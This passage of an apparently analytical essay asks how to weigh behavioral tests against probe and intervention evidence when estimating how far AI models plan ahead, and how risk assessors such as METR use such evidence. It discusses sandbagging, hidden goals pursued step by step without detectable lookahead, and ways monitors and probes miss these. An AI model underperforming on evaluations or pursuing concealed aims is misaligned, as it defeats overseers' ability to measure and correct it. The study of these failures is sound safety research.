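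The first figure is zero by definition, because the researchers selected puzzles that the network failed without search. The rest of the top row shows that the complete engine solves nearly all of them with a modest amount of search, so an evaluator who tested only the network would wrongly conclude that Leela can't solve them. The network's bias still matters when time is short, and an evaluator who tested the engine only with a large search budget would miss it.

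The search program recovers these moves by trying them and having the value head evaluate the resulting positions afresh, without reading the suppressed plan. The engine's success is therefore evidence about what the whole system can do, not further evidence of lookahead within the original forward pass.

A language-model agent's low score without aids such as written reasoning, tools and the chance to try again may likewise be a poor guide to how it performs with them. But the comparison with chess is limited, because Leela's search program can list every legal move and evaluate each result fairly reliably, while a language agent has to think of an option before it can check it. Sandmann and colleagues argue that a reasoning model with a strong bias against the right approach might rarely try it, so training would seldom reward it. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

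The researchers tested whether Leela's training favored the safe moves. The network learns to match the moves that the search program explores most. On the forgotten puzzles, the search settings used in training put an average of 93% of the visits on the right move. Training would therefore have favored the solution if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. Leela seems to have learned a preference for safe moves that works in ordinary games but fails in these rare positions.

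### Beyond one network and one kind of puzzle

All the causal tests above used a single network or a lightly retrained copy of it. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks of different sizes, but did not check whether the same bias caused them.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a related case in BT4, a newer Leela network. In a position with an immediate checkmate, the network gave the checkmate a probability of 29% and another move 36%. When they suppressed a feature that detects the player's own pawn on one square near the king, the checkmate's probability rose to 91%. They conclude that the network had given too much weight to defense. However, the move the network preferred was itself a capture that gave check, so this explanation is less obvious than it sounds. The case also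 involves hardly any lookahead, since the checkmate takes only one move.

The choice of puzzles makes overrides look more common than they are in normal play, because most positions in a real game have no winning sacrifice to overlook. Even among the general puzzles, the reported recovery rates imply that only about 450 of 10,000 were forgotten, compared with nearly 8,900 solved.

Chess is also useful because researchers know the right answer, which is true of few other tasks. Across the two large puzzle sets, the final layer corrected a wrong move from the next-to-last layer about 5,500 times and discarded a right one about 3,800 times. Without the solutions, researchers couldn't tell whether a change had discarded a right move or fixed a mistake. Anyone who found an unused plan in a language model's middle layers would face the same problem.

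### Similar overrides in language models

The closest large comparison in language models is on factual recall. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions such as where a person was born. In 23% to 42% of failures, the logit lens recovered the right answer from the middle layers, but the model later favored a different one.

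Ruscio and Thompson used a lower standard than the one for forgotten puzzles. The right answer only had to score higher than up to eight answers to similar questions, whereas in Leela the right move had to be the top choice. The result also depended on how they read the hidden states. When they added two other methods, all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures.

The readable answers were also no closer to being chosen. The researchers strengthened the right answer in the final hidden state to a level typical of the model's successes. This usually corrected the first token, but most of the full answers were still wrong. It corrected the first token less often for readable answers than for unreadable ones that had started equally far behind. Unlike steering Leela against caution, this intervention also required knowing the right answer.

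Other evidence that models override correct answers is mixed. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) cites research in which false examples in a prompt overrode a correct internal answer at a critical layer. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) found that mistakes began early in 73 sound clips that a model understood from the audio but not from its own written caption. When the model worked from the caption, a wrong concept typically took over at about the depth where right answers usually appear, and the model never revised it. But the captions had left out the decisive sound, so there may have been no right answer to override.

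None of these language-model studies tests lookahead. The closest example that does is Hanna and Ameisen's experiment on "a" and "an", in which some Qwen3 models wrote "a" even though they had begun to represent "accountant". As in Leela, a usually reliable habit prevailed over information about a later step. But the models' plan for "accountant" may have been too weak to affect the article, whereas in many of the forgotten puzzles the winning move was already Leela's top choice one layer before the end.

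## Finding out why two estimates conflict

When a behavioral estimate and an internal estimate disagree, the problem may be in the comparison, the behavior or the tools used to look inside the model. The table gives one test for each common cause, roughly in the order an investigator should try them. The early tests take little effort and often make the later ones unnecessary.

| Pattern | Possible cause | Test | Result that supports this cause |
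|---|---|---|---|
| Any conflict | Different unit, task or setting | Repeat both measurements under the same conditions | The conflict disappears |
| Behavior low | Biased answer format | Compare the model's output scores for each possible answer | The scores favor right answers even though the text doesn't |
| Behavior low | Weak elicitation | Allow written reasoning or tools, or train on a few correct answers | Performance rises beyond what correcting the format achieves |
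| Behavior low | Override | Suppress the preference that seems to displace the answer | The right answer returns |
| Behavior low | Deliberate underperformance | Give the same problems with and without signs that someone is measuring ability | Performance drops only when the signs are present |
| Internal reading high | Information comes from the input | Predict the same property from the input alone | The prediction is about as accurate |
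| Internal reading high | Information goes unused | Change it and let the model continue | The output stays the same |
| Internal reading low | Search in the wrong place | Patch more layers and positions | An effect appears |
| Internal reading low | Plan held in written text | Edit the plan in the text | Later steps follow the edit |

### Matching the unit, the task and the setting

Some estimates seem to conflict only because they were measured differently. In four-in-a-row, for example, Chen and colleagues counted 1.78 plies in models' written reasoning, while the 4 to 6 plies for people were fitted to their moves. Estimates in tokens also depend on the method. As Nainani and colleagues point out, a probe's designer usually fixes how far ahead it predicts, so a probe built to predict four tokens ahead cannot reveal a plan that extends forty tokens ahead.

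Whether the model may write out its reasoning can matter even more. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a conflict between two measurements that disappeared once both used the same setting. The study concerns harmful dispositions, so it isn't evidence about how far ahead models plan, but it is useful here because it compares the two kinds of measurement on models given known amounts of harmful training.

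Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model, on answers to 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers varied between copies, from none to all. The behavioral test had 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needed. Another language model classified the replies. For the internal reading, Kaplan measured how far the hidden states had moved along a direction associated with power-seeking. Every comparison in the table is with a copy trained only on correct answers.

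| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal shift, as a percentage of the shift at 100% harmful | 20 | 49 | 71 | 94 | 100 |
| Drop in acceptable replies, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Drop in acceptable replies, reasoning off (points) | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning on, the behavioral test detected nothing until 90% of the training answers were harmful. But Kaplan had taken the internal readings with reasoning off. When the behavioral test also ran with reasoning off, the two measures rose together, and each had reached 71% of its full shift when 75% of the training answers were harmful. At that same percentage, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four fifths of the behavioral change.

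The internal readings were sensitive but not specific. Training on correct answers alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful answers then moved it, although it did not make the model's replies more self-interested. Comparing a retrained model only with the original would therefore have raised a false alarm. The behavioral test was specific for self-interest but not for refusals. With reasoning off, the copy trained on correct answers refused 31 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original model.

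The internal readings' lead over behavior was also smaller than it looks in the table. Two copies trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 16% of the full shift, so the 20% reading when a quarter of the training data was harmful barely exceeds the variation between seeds. The 4.7-point behavioral drop at that dose was also too small for the test to detect reliably. Most of the apparent delay in behavior came from the reasoning setting.

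### When behavior looks too weak

A single failed test doesn't prove that an ability is absent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the question's wording. Language models can fail for similarly shallow reasons, and the failure may occur at the last step, where the model turns its computation into a word.

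Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied such a case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, each with some premises and a possible conclusion, and asked it to answer YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. Half the conclusions followed, and each of the others differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

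Villuri and colleagues then compared three levels of access to the model. At the lowest level, a tester sees only the written answer. With the output scores, she can subtract the model's score for NO from its score for YES. With the hidden states, she can train a probe. The first row of the table gives the share of right answers. The other rows give the probability that a valid conclusion gets a higher reading than an invalid one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

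| Level of access | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| Output scores | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The smallest model's scores usually ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones, but YES scored higher than NO on every problem, so the model always answered YES. The researchers therefore counted an answer as YES only when its lead over NO exceeded a cutoff. They chose the cutoff on problems with 29 logical structures and tested it on a thirtieth, repeating this for each structure. Changing this one number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median lead as the cutoff worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

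Most of the knowledge that seemed hidden in the model was therefore visible in its output scores. A probe is worth using when it clearly beats those scores. Here the probe beat them by 0.076 for the smallest model and by about 0.01 for the two larger ones. The 8-billion-parameter model's written answers were weaker because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO.

Comparing the levels also shows when there is nothing to recover. In a second task, the smallest model had to judge whether a series of moves on a grid ended at a given position, and again it always answered YES. For paths of four to six moves, the output scores reached only 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so the model had probably not worked out the answer. For two or three moves, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70, so the hidden states held information that a new cutoff on the output scores could not have recovered.

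A new cutoff also fails if the model's scores rank invalid conclusions above valid ones. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, its ranking score fell to 0.03 with one ordering of the options. The model was distinguishing valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but attaching the wrong letter to each.

These tasks don't require lookahead, and the models were small, but the same comparison would work for planning. The smallest Qwen3 models that Hanna and Ameisen tested never wrote "an" before a noun such as "accountant". Before training a probe, a researcher could check whether the models still gave "an" a higher probability before "accountant" than before "plumber". If they did, they had some information about the coming noun, but their bias toward "a" kept it from showing in what they wrote.

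*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports another large gap. A probe on Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.873 at recognizing test prompts, while the model's answers were right 50.8% of the time. The paper suggests unreliable formatting as a possible cause, because many responses were unreadable. But its accuracy figure counts only the readable ones, so missing answers can't explain the whole gap. A bias toward one answer might explain it, and the model's output scores would show such a bias.

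The investigator should check the output scores before trying better prompts, because prompts can correct the same bias that a new cutoff corrects. Four worked examples raised Qwen3-0.6B to 81.4%, almost the same as the new cutoff did, mainly by balancing YES against NO. Having the model write out its reasoning raised it to 90.2%, more than any cutoff could. That extra gain is better evidence of weak elicitation, because the model seems to have needed the additional computation.

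Estimates can also conflict because of an override, in which the right answer ranks first inside the network but loses its place before the output. In chess, Sandmann and colleagues tested for this by steering Leela against its bias toward safe moves. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention layer, so the final MLP layer must have displaced it.

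### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If developers would restrict or retrain a model that scored high on a test of dangerous abilities, a model with goals of its own would have a reason to score low. A developer could also train a model to hide an ability, either deliberately or by accident in a failed attempt to remove it. In all these cases, behavior gives only a lower limit on what the model can do, so a test of long tasks would understate how far ahead it can plan.

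Very low scores can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming. Someone who cannot tell which of two answers is right will score about 50%, so a score far below that requires some knowledge of the right answers. Neuropsychologists use this principle to detect patients who feign memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested it on small language models instructed to underperform, but the models mostly favored one answer position instead of avoiding the right answer. That looks like an ordinary format bias, so a score near chance doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance.

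The evidence that internal methods can detect deliberate underperformance is encouraging but thin. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those two. When it wasn't allowed to train the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. Its probes for deception gave high readings for one of the underperforming models on many tasks, but the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on those readings. The probes failed on the other underperforming model and raised false alarms over harmless habits such as double negatives.

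Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It also raised some honest models' scores by about 10 percentage points, so it is better at removing underperformance than at proving it. Taylor and colleagues say they tested too few models to estimate detection rates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that used hidden states alone to flag a version of Gemma-2 that does badly on multiple-choice questions. In both studies, researchers had trained the models to underperform. A model that underperforms because of its own reasoning might be easier or harder to catch.

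### When the internal reading looks too strong

A strong probe result may come from the input or from information that the model never uses. The first explanation is easier to check, because a researcher can remove whatever a plan would require and retrain the probe.

Villuri and colleagues deleted the premises from their logic problems to see how much the probe's score depended on them. The score fell from 0.962 to 0.817. It stayed far above chance because many of the invalid conclusions were implausible in themselves. When the valid and invalid conclusions used the same words with the roles swapped, the score fell from 0.915 to 0.592, so most of the signal on those problems did depend on comparing the conclusion with the premises. Someone probing for the last step of an agent's plan could similarly hide the goal and see how much accuracy remains.

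Sometimes the visible text makes the hidden states unnecessary. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted which of the 4-billion-parameter model's conclusions were correct. These features scored 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states.

If the signal survives these checks, only an intervention can settle whether the model uses it. Ma and Rui could decode the rhyme in Qwen3-32B's couplets at the line break, but patching that position almost never changed the rhyme, so in that case the intervention is the better guide to what the model does.

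### When the internal reading looks too weak

A negative result is weak evidence if the search was narrow. Most of the open models in the couplet studies relied on the last word of the first line, so patching only the line break would have missed the information these models used. Patching more positions at once guards against this.

A negative result is also more useful if the researcher states how small an effect the test could have detected. Jacopin does this for Gemma-2-2B, where the patching test would have detected a change of rhyme in as few as 1.4% of lines.

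If a thorough search finds no plan inside the model, the plan may be in the text. On the counting task Parity, Xu and colleagues' Tele-Lens probe could not predict the answer until the model had written out nearly all of its count. To test an agent, a researcher could change a late step in its saved list and see what the agent does when it reaches that step. If it follows the edited step, it is working from the list, but if it reverts to the original, it either has another copy of the plan or has worked the step out again from the goal. Changing the goal's wording in the same run would help separate these two explanations, since only a stored copy would still lead the agent to the original step.

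### How much each result should change the estimate

Real tests are imperfect, so an investigator can rarely accept one result and dismiss the other. The following calculation shows how to combine both results. Its figures are illustrative because nobody has measured the actual rates for planning.

Suppose an investigator examines 1,000 cases and expects 20% of them to involve a plan. Her probe flags 90% of the cases with a plan and 40% of the cases without one. She then intervenes on every flagged case. The intervention detects 60% of the plans and gives a false positive in 5% of the cases without one.

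| Stage | Cases with a plan | Cases without a plan | Chance of a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Probe positive | 180 | 320 | 36% |
| Probe positive, intervention positive | 108 | 16 | 87% |
| Probe positive, intervention negative | 72 | 304 | 19% |

A positive probe result is weak evidence of a plan, because most of the cases the probe flags have none. A positive intervention result is much stronger evidence because the intervention has so few false alarms. If the intervention result is negative, the chance of a plan returns almost exactly to what it was before the probe. It doesn't fall further because the intervention misses 40% of real plans. A negative probe result would have been stronger evidence against a plan, since only 20 of the 500 cases with that result, or 4%, involve one.

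The calculation assumes that the two tests make mistakes independently. This is doubtful if the intervention steers along the direction the probe found, since both may respond to the same irrelevant feature. If this raised the intervention's false positive rate from 5% to 15% among the cases the probe flagged, two positive results would imply a 69% chance of a plan instead of 87%.

### Why nobody knows the real error rates

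To count hits and false alarms, researchers need cases where they already know whether the model planned. In ordinary language tasks, they usually check a probe against an intervention, or either one against behavior. These are the estimates in dispute, so comparing them cannot reveal an error they share.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so in some cases the right answer is certain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trains a probe on a language model with random weights, and the probe still predicts better than chance whether a film review is positive. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity because it made so many comparisons that some were bound to show activity by chance.

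However, random networks are easy cases. Tests on them can't show how often a method wrongly finds a plan in a trained model that has learned a lot about its task but doesn't look ahead. To measure that, researchers need trained models whose internal workings they have partly determined in advance.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe's error rates can be measured for lying. It used two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, though only one had been trained to have it. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones. The planning literature lacks measured error rates of this kind.

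### Training models to have a known planning depth

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) describes a puzzle that could supply such rates for planning. Several branches of equal length lead away from one starting point. The model is given a list of all the links and the end point of one branch, and must immediately name the first step toward it. Since every branch looks the same near the start, the model can beat guessing only by tracing the connection through every intermediate point. The length of the branches therefore sets how many steps the model must work out without writing them down.

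A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to solve the puzzle with three steps but not four. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B solved it with five steps after training on it, and GPT-5.4 solved it with seven from examples in its prompt alone. Models went from near-perfect accuracy to guessing when the branches grew by one step. When models could write out the path, they learned to solve 20-step puzzles almost immediately.

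Researchers could train many such models at different depths and give them to a second team without the labels. The hit rate of the second team's method is the share of successful models in which it finds a plan, and its false-alarm rate is the share of models without a plan in which it finds one anyway. The second team could also estimate each model's depth, which would show whether its method can distinguish three steps from five. Including models that write out the path would test whether the method can recognize a plan held in text.

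Models that seem to have no plan need to be treated with care, because a model that guesses may still have traced part of the path internally without its answer showing it. When language models faced longer branches than they had trained on, many of their wrong answers were points on the correct branch, so they had clearly traced part of it. A cleaner comparison would use models trained on the same puzzles with the right first step already marked, so that they never need to look ahead.

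*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) suggests another comparison, between a transformer trained to predict its own next hidden state and models trained only to predict the next token. It reports that the first solved puzzles of this type that the others failed. Both kinds of model see the same puzzles, so a probe can't distinguish them by reading the input, but it might detect some other effect of the difference in training.

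Estimating a method's error rates reliably would take many models. If it raised one false alarm among 20 models without a plan, its true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to 25%. Ten false alarms among 200 such models would narrow the range to about 2% to 9%. Testing one model on thousands of prompts can't replace testing many models, because the results all depend on the same learned mechanism. Small transformers take little enough compute that training 200 is practical.

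The rates might not carry over to other tasks. The puzzle has one correct path and a plan of fixed length, while an agent rewriting a large program has many acceptable plans and can revise them as it goes. Researchers could reduce this problem by training the language model they want to assess on the puzzle and calibrating their methods on that model. Even then, the rates would probably be optimistic for real work, where nobody knows in advance what the plan should look like. But if a method cannot distinguish a three-step plan from a five-step plan on this puzzle, researchers would have little reason to trust it on an agent's plans.

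## Which estimate should govern a risk assessment

Developers have to decide how much to let a model do long before anyone has measured the error rates of behavioral tests and studies of hidden states. When the two disagree, which one a risk assessor should believe depends on the risk. The assessor should rely on behavior to judge whether a model can finish a long project, but mostly on causally tested internal evidence to judge whether it can follow a plan that it doesn't write down.

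### What assessors use now

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews these reports. Most of the evidence METR describes about the models' abilities is behavioral or consists of people's opinions about the models' behavior.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model already passed so many tasks in most of the tests of autonomous work that those tests could no longer measure how much more it could do. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the judgment therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if 16 people chosen at random all gave the same answer, one in six of their colleagues could still disagree.

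In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) also criticized how the survey framed its questions and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a whole field. In a separate review of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used its time-horizon measurements to help judge what the model could do.

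In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model had sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it had chosen poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

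Three months later, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from past trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests during ten business days of access. It could read the model's written reasoning, but none of the main evidence it lists comes from hidden states.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. The companies shared their internal models' unedited written reasoning with METR, along with nonpublic information about what the models could do. But written reasoning is still output, so it can't show what a model works out without writing.

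The behavioral evidence is also becoming less informative. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

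### When low risk depends on limited ability

Anthropic's reports also cover the risk that a model works against its own developer. On this subject, *Risk Report* (August 2026) first claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the mechanisms Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. Several later claims depend on this one, because the absence of visible sabotage is reassuring only if a model that attempted sabotage would probably have left evidence. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly as models grow.

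Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and trusted the safeguards and the models' training less. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions.

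The risk assessment therefore depends heavily on the estimate of ability. As models improve, the main reason for calling the risk low will weaken, but methods that can't detect a higher risk may keep giving the same reassuring result.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can carry out hidden plans, and she finds no sign of this ability. If her methods would detect 90% of such models and never give a false positive, the chance falls to about 1%. If they would detect only 30%, it falls only to about 7%.

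### Going by behavior

The simplest rule is to go by what the model does. A model can cause harm only through its outputs, and success on a behavioral test proves that it can do at least what the test required. Such a test can also resemble the work that worries the assessor, whereas a probe result in tokens is hard to convert reliably into days of work. If a model has finished a two-week software project, it is capable of that project even if a probe finds that it looks only five tokens ahead. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5 broadly followed this approach.

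A success shows only the least a model can do, and a risk assessor usually needs to know whether it could do something worse than anything it has done so far. A test on which the model already scores near the maximum can't show the upper limit of its ability. Failures are also a poor guide to that limit, because the model may have had bad prompts or the wrong tools, or may have failed on purpose. In chess, for example, Leela's network alone missed thousands of puzzles that the full engine nearly always solved.

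Defenders of the rule can reply that these are faults of particular tests. Evaluators can train the model on examples of the task, give it better tools and write harder tasks. METR took this view of Mythos 5 and said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone.

Evaluators have trouble keeping up with the models. If the task-length horizon doubles every 3.6 months and a new set of tasks takes six months to build, the horizon will more than triple before the tasks are ready. To be useful on the first day, the new tasks would have to be over three times as long as any that current models can reliably be tested on.

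Better tests can therefore keep the rule usable for questions about what a model can accomplish, though they require increasing resources. They help much less with questions about how the model does it. An agent with a secret plan and an agent with no plan might both complete the test project properly, and the evaluator would see the same result.

### Letting internal evidence raise an estimate but never lower it

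A more cautious assessor might accept internal evidence only when it points to greater ability than the behavioral tests showed, because underestimating a dangerous model is usually worse than overestimating a harmless one. Finding a usable plan in hidden states can reveal an ability that the tests missed, but researchers may fail to find a plan just because they looked at the wrong layer.

The rule makes more sense as a policy about safeguards than as a rule about what to believe. Under that policy, a developer may not relax safeguards just because a search found nothing. As a rule about belief, it can't be right, because the assessor's estimate before a test has to equal the average of the possible estimates after it, weighted by how likely each result is. If finding a plan would raise the estimate, finding none must lower it, if only slightly.

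Even then, false alarms are a serious problem. If a method wrongly finds a plan 5% of the time, 20 independent tests on a model with no plan have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and under this rule no later result can cancel it. Such alarms are plausible, because in Kaplan's experiment harmless training alone shifted an internal reading associated with power-seeking.

Each alarm might delay a useful model by weeks. Worse, developers would have little reason to run a test that could only count against their models, so a rule meant to encourage caution could lead them to stop running it.

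Both problems have partial remedies. Confirming every alarm with a second independent test, also wrong 5% of the time, would cut the chance of a false alarm in the example from 64% to about 5%. Restrictions could then apply only after the second test confirmed the alarm. Regulators or customers could require the tests to keep developers from avoiding them.

The ban on lowering an estimate should also end once researchers know how often a method finds real plans. If a method found 95% of the plans researchers had deliberately trained into similar models, ignoring its negative results would be unreasonable. Until then, the ban is a sensible default for safeguards but a poor way to estimate what a model can do.

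### Counting only causal tests

Hanna and Ameisen require causal evidence for any claim of unwritten planning. They set this standard for research, but an assessor could adopt it too, because information that never affects an output can't cause harm.

One weakness is that a model may later use information that it doesn't use now. In some of the Qwen3 models that wrongly wrote "a" before "accountant", boosting the features for the noun made "an" much more likely. A little extra training might have done the same. An assessor who dismissed a strong probe result because the model wasn't using the information could miss an ability that someone else could bring out with little effort.

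A bigger problem is that outsiders can rarely run causal tests on the models that matter most. Circuit studies of open models with more than 8 billion parameters are still rare, partly because few large open models have transcoders. Outsiders also lack the weights of closed models. Computing power isn't the main obstacle for small models. Hanna and Ameisen recommend three terabytes of disk space, but their experiments take about a day on one H200, a powerful AI chip.

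Even with access, an intervention may produce a negative result only because it missed the plan. A strict causal rule would therefore leave many assessments of frontier models without usable internal evidence, and readers might mistake that lack for evidence that the models don't plan.

The best reply is that developers have the weights and could run the tests while an outside reviewer chose the prompts and checked the results. After an Anthropic announcement about independent evaluators, Jurkovic and colleagues expect the terms of future reviews to differ from those of their own.

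Giving reviewers more access doesn't necessarily let the public check their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided extensive nonpublic data but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. Causal tests on closed models would probably involve a similar arrangement.

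A less strict version of the rule is workable. An assessor can use a probe result to justify further tests and an intervention to justify changing the estimate. If nobody can intervene, the assessor should record that the question is still open.

### Can it finish the job?

These rules assume that one kind of evidence should always take precedence. An assessor could instead decide what she needs to know, then use the measurement most likely to differ depending on the answer. For an agent that works alone for days, she needs to know whether it can finish a long project by any method, and whether it can pursue a plan it doesn't write down.

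If the risk depends on whether a model can finish a project, the behavioral estimate should govern, because the test measures that ability directly, whatever combination of hidden states, notes and tools produces it. A finding of short internal lookahead is almost no evidence that the model can't finish, since an agent can keep its plan in a file.

Internal evidence can still help an assessor decide what to test next. If a model fails a project but has a usable plan for it, the failure may have come from poor tools or a mistake in execution. The assessor should test the model again with better elicitation before estimating the upper limit of its abilities.

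### Can it follow a plan that it doesn't write down?

Short internal lookahead is much more relevant when a plan appears nowhere in the text, because the plan then has to exist in the hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen apply their results to scheming, in which a model works toward a secret goal. They found little complex planning in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and even the largest rarely planned several tokens ahead, which is some reassurance about those models.

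They do not extend that reassurance to larger models. When they steered Qwen3 models toward a particular word in a children's story, the larger models more often built a suitable phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". They conclude that unwritten planning seems to improve with scale and that researchers should monitor it as models grow.

They think models learn to plan piecemeal, with separate mechanisms for different tasks, which is another reason for caution. A model may learn to plan for "an" because the word is so common in training, yet never learn to plan a couplet. If so, failing to find planning in couplets is weak evidence about how the same model would approach sabotage.

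The way developers train agents may matter too. In ordinary next-token training, the model always continues from the correct text, so a bad choice never affects the text it has to continue. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own choices, and a bad one can spoil the final result. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may create more pressure to plan. If they are right, models trained heavily on long tasks could plan further ahead than Qwen3 does, even at the same size.

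The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes tests that UK AISI published in December 2026. It reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

At the growth rate Greenblatt measured in 2025, the figure would have been only about nine minutes by then. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Greenblatt's times were for typical competitors. Those competitors would probably need more than 40 minutes for the problems Astra solved, so a like-for-like comparison would probably show a larger gap.

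A model can solve a 40-minute problem one step at a time, so this doesn't prove that Astra can form a hidden plan. But Astra can do far more work without writing it out than earlier models could, so results from small Qwen3 models are a poor guide to what it could plan.

It also weakens an older argument for low risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered whether a model might reason harmfully by "instinct", with nothing in its written reasoning to alert a monitor. METR thought this unlikely partly because the models' ability was limited. That argument needs rechecking whenever models get better at unwritten reasoning.

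Assessments of this risk may go out of date quickly. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that help overseers catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A developer that changes a model's architecture or training method should therefore repeat the tests for unwritten planning, even if the model's ordinary scores barely change.

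Short lookahead also does not rule out one kind of secret plan. A model could have a standing aim, such as weakening a company's security, and work out one small step toward it each time it acts. The steps would add up, but a test for words planned far ahead would find nothing, because no hidden state ever represents a step far in the future.

Hanna and Ameisen recognize that a hidden goal might drive a model's behavior without producing any single word that reveals it. They suggest starting from a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a recommendation, and tracing back what caused it. Researchers would first need to find a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to the action. The method could reveal a persistent goal even in a model with very short lookahead.

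### Who chooses the question?

Choosing the evidence to suit the question gives the assessor a lot of discretion, which she could abuse. A developer that wanted to release a model could cite the model's failures on long tasks when asked about its abilities, and its short lookahead when asked about secret plans. If either result became inconvenient, the developer could redefine the question.

Standards can change, as when Anthropic's August report updated the threshold for the automation of AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over an earlier change to the company's safety policy. Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Some such changes are surely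 justified, but outsiders can't easily tell them from changes that merely suit the company.

Fixed rules still leave room for discretion. An assessor who goes only by behavior chooses the tasks, the tools and how hard to try to bring out the model's best performance. One who accepts only causal evidence decides which layers to alter and how large an effect must be to count.

Before testing begins, the assessor should write down the question, the evidence that will answer it, and the result that would change her decision. She should also state what will happen if nobody can collect that evidence. An outside reviewer can then check whether she kept to the plan. If she has good reasons to depart from it, she will have to give them openly.

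### A failed task and a working plan

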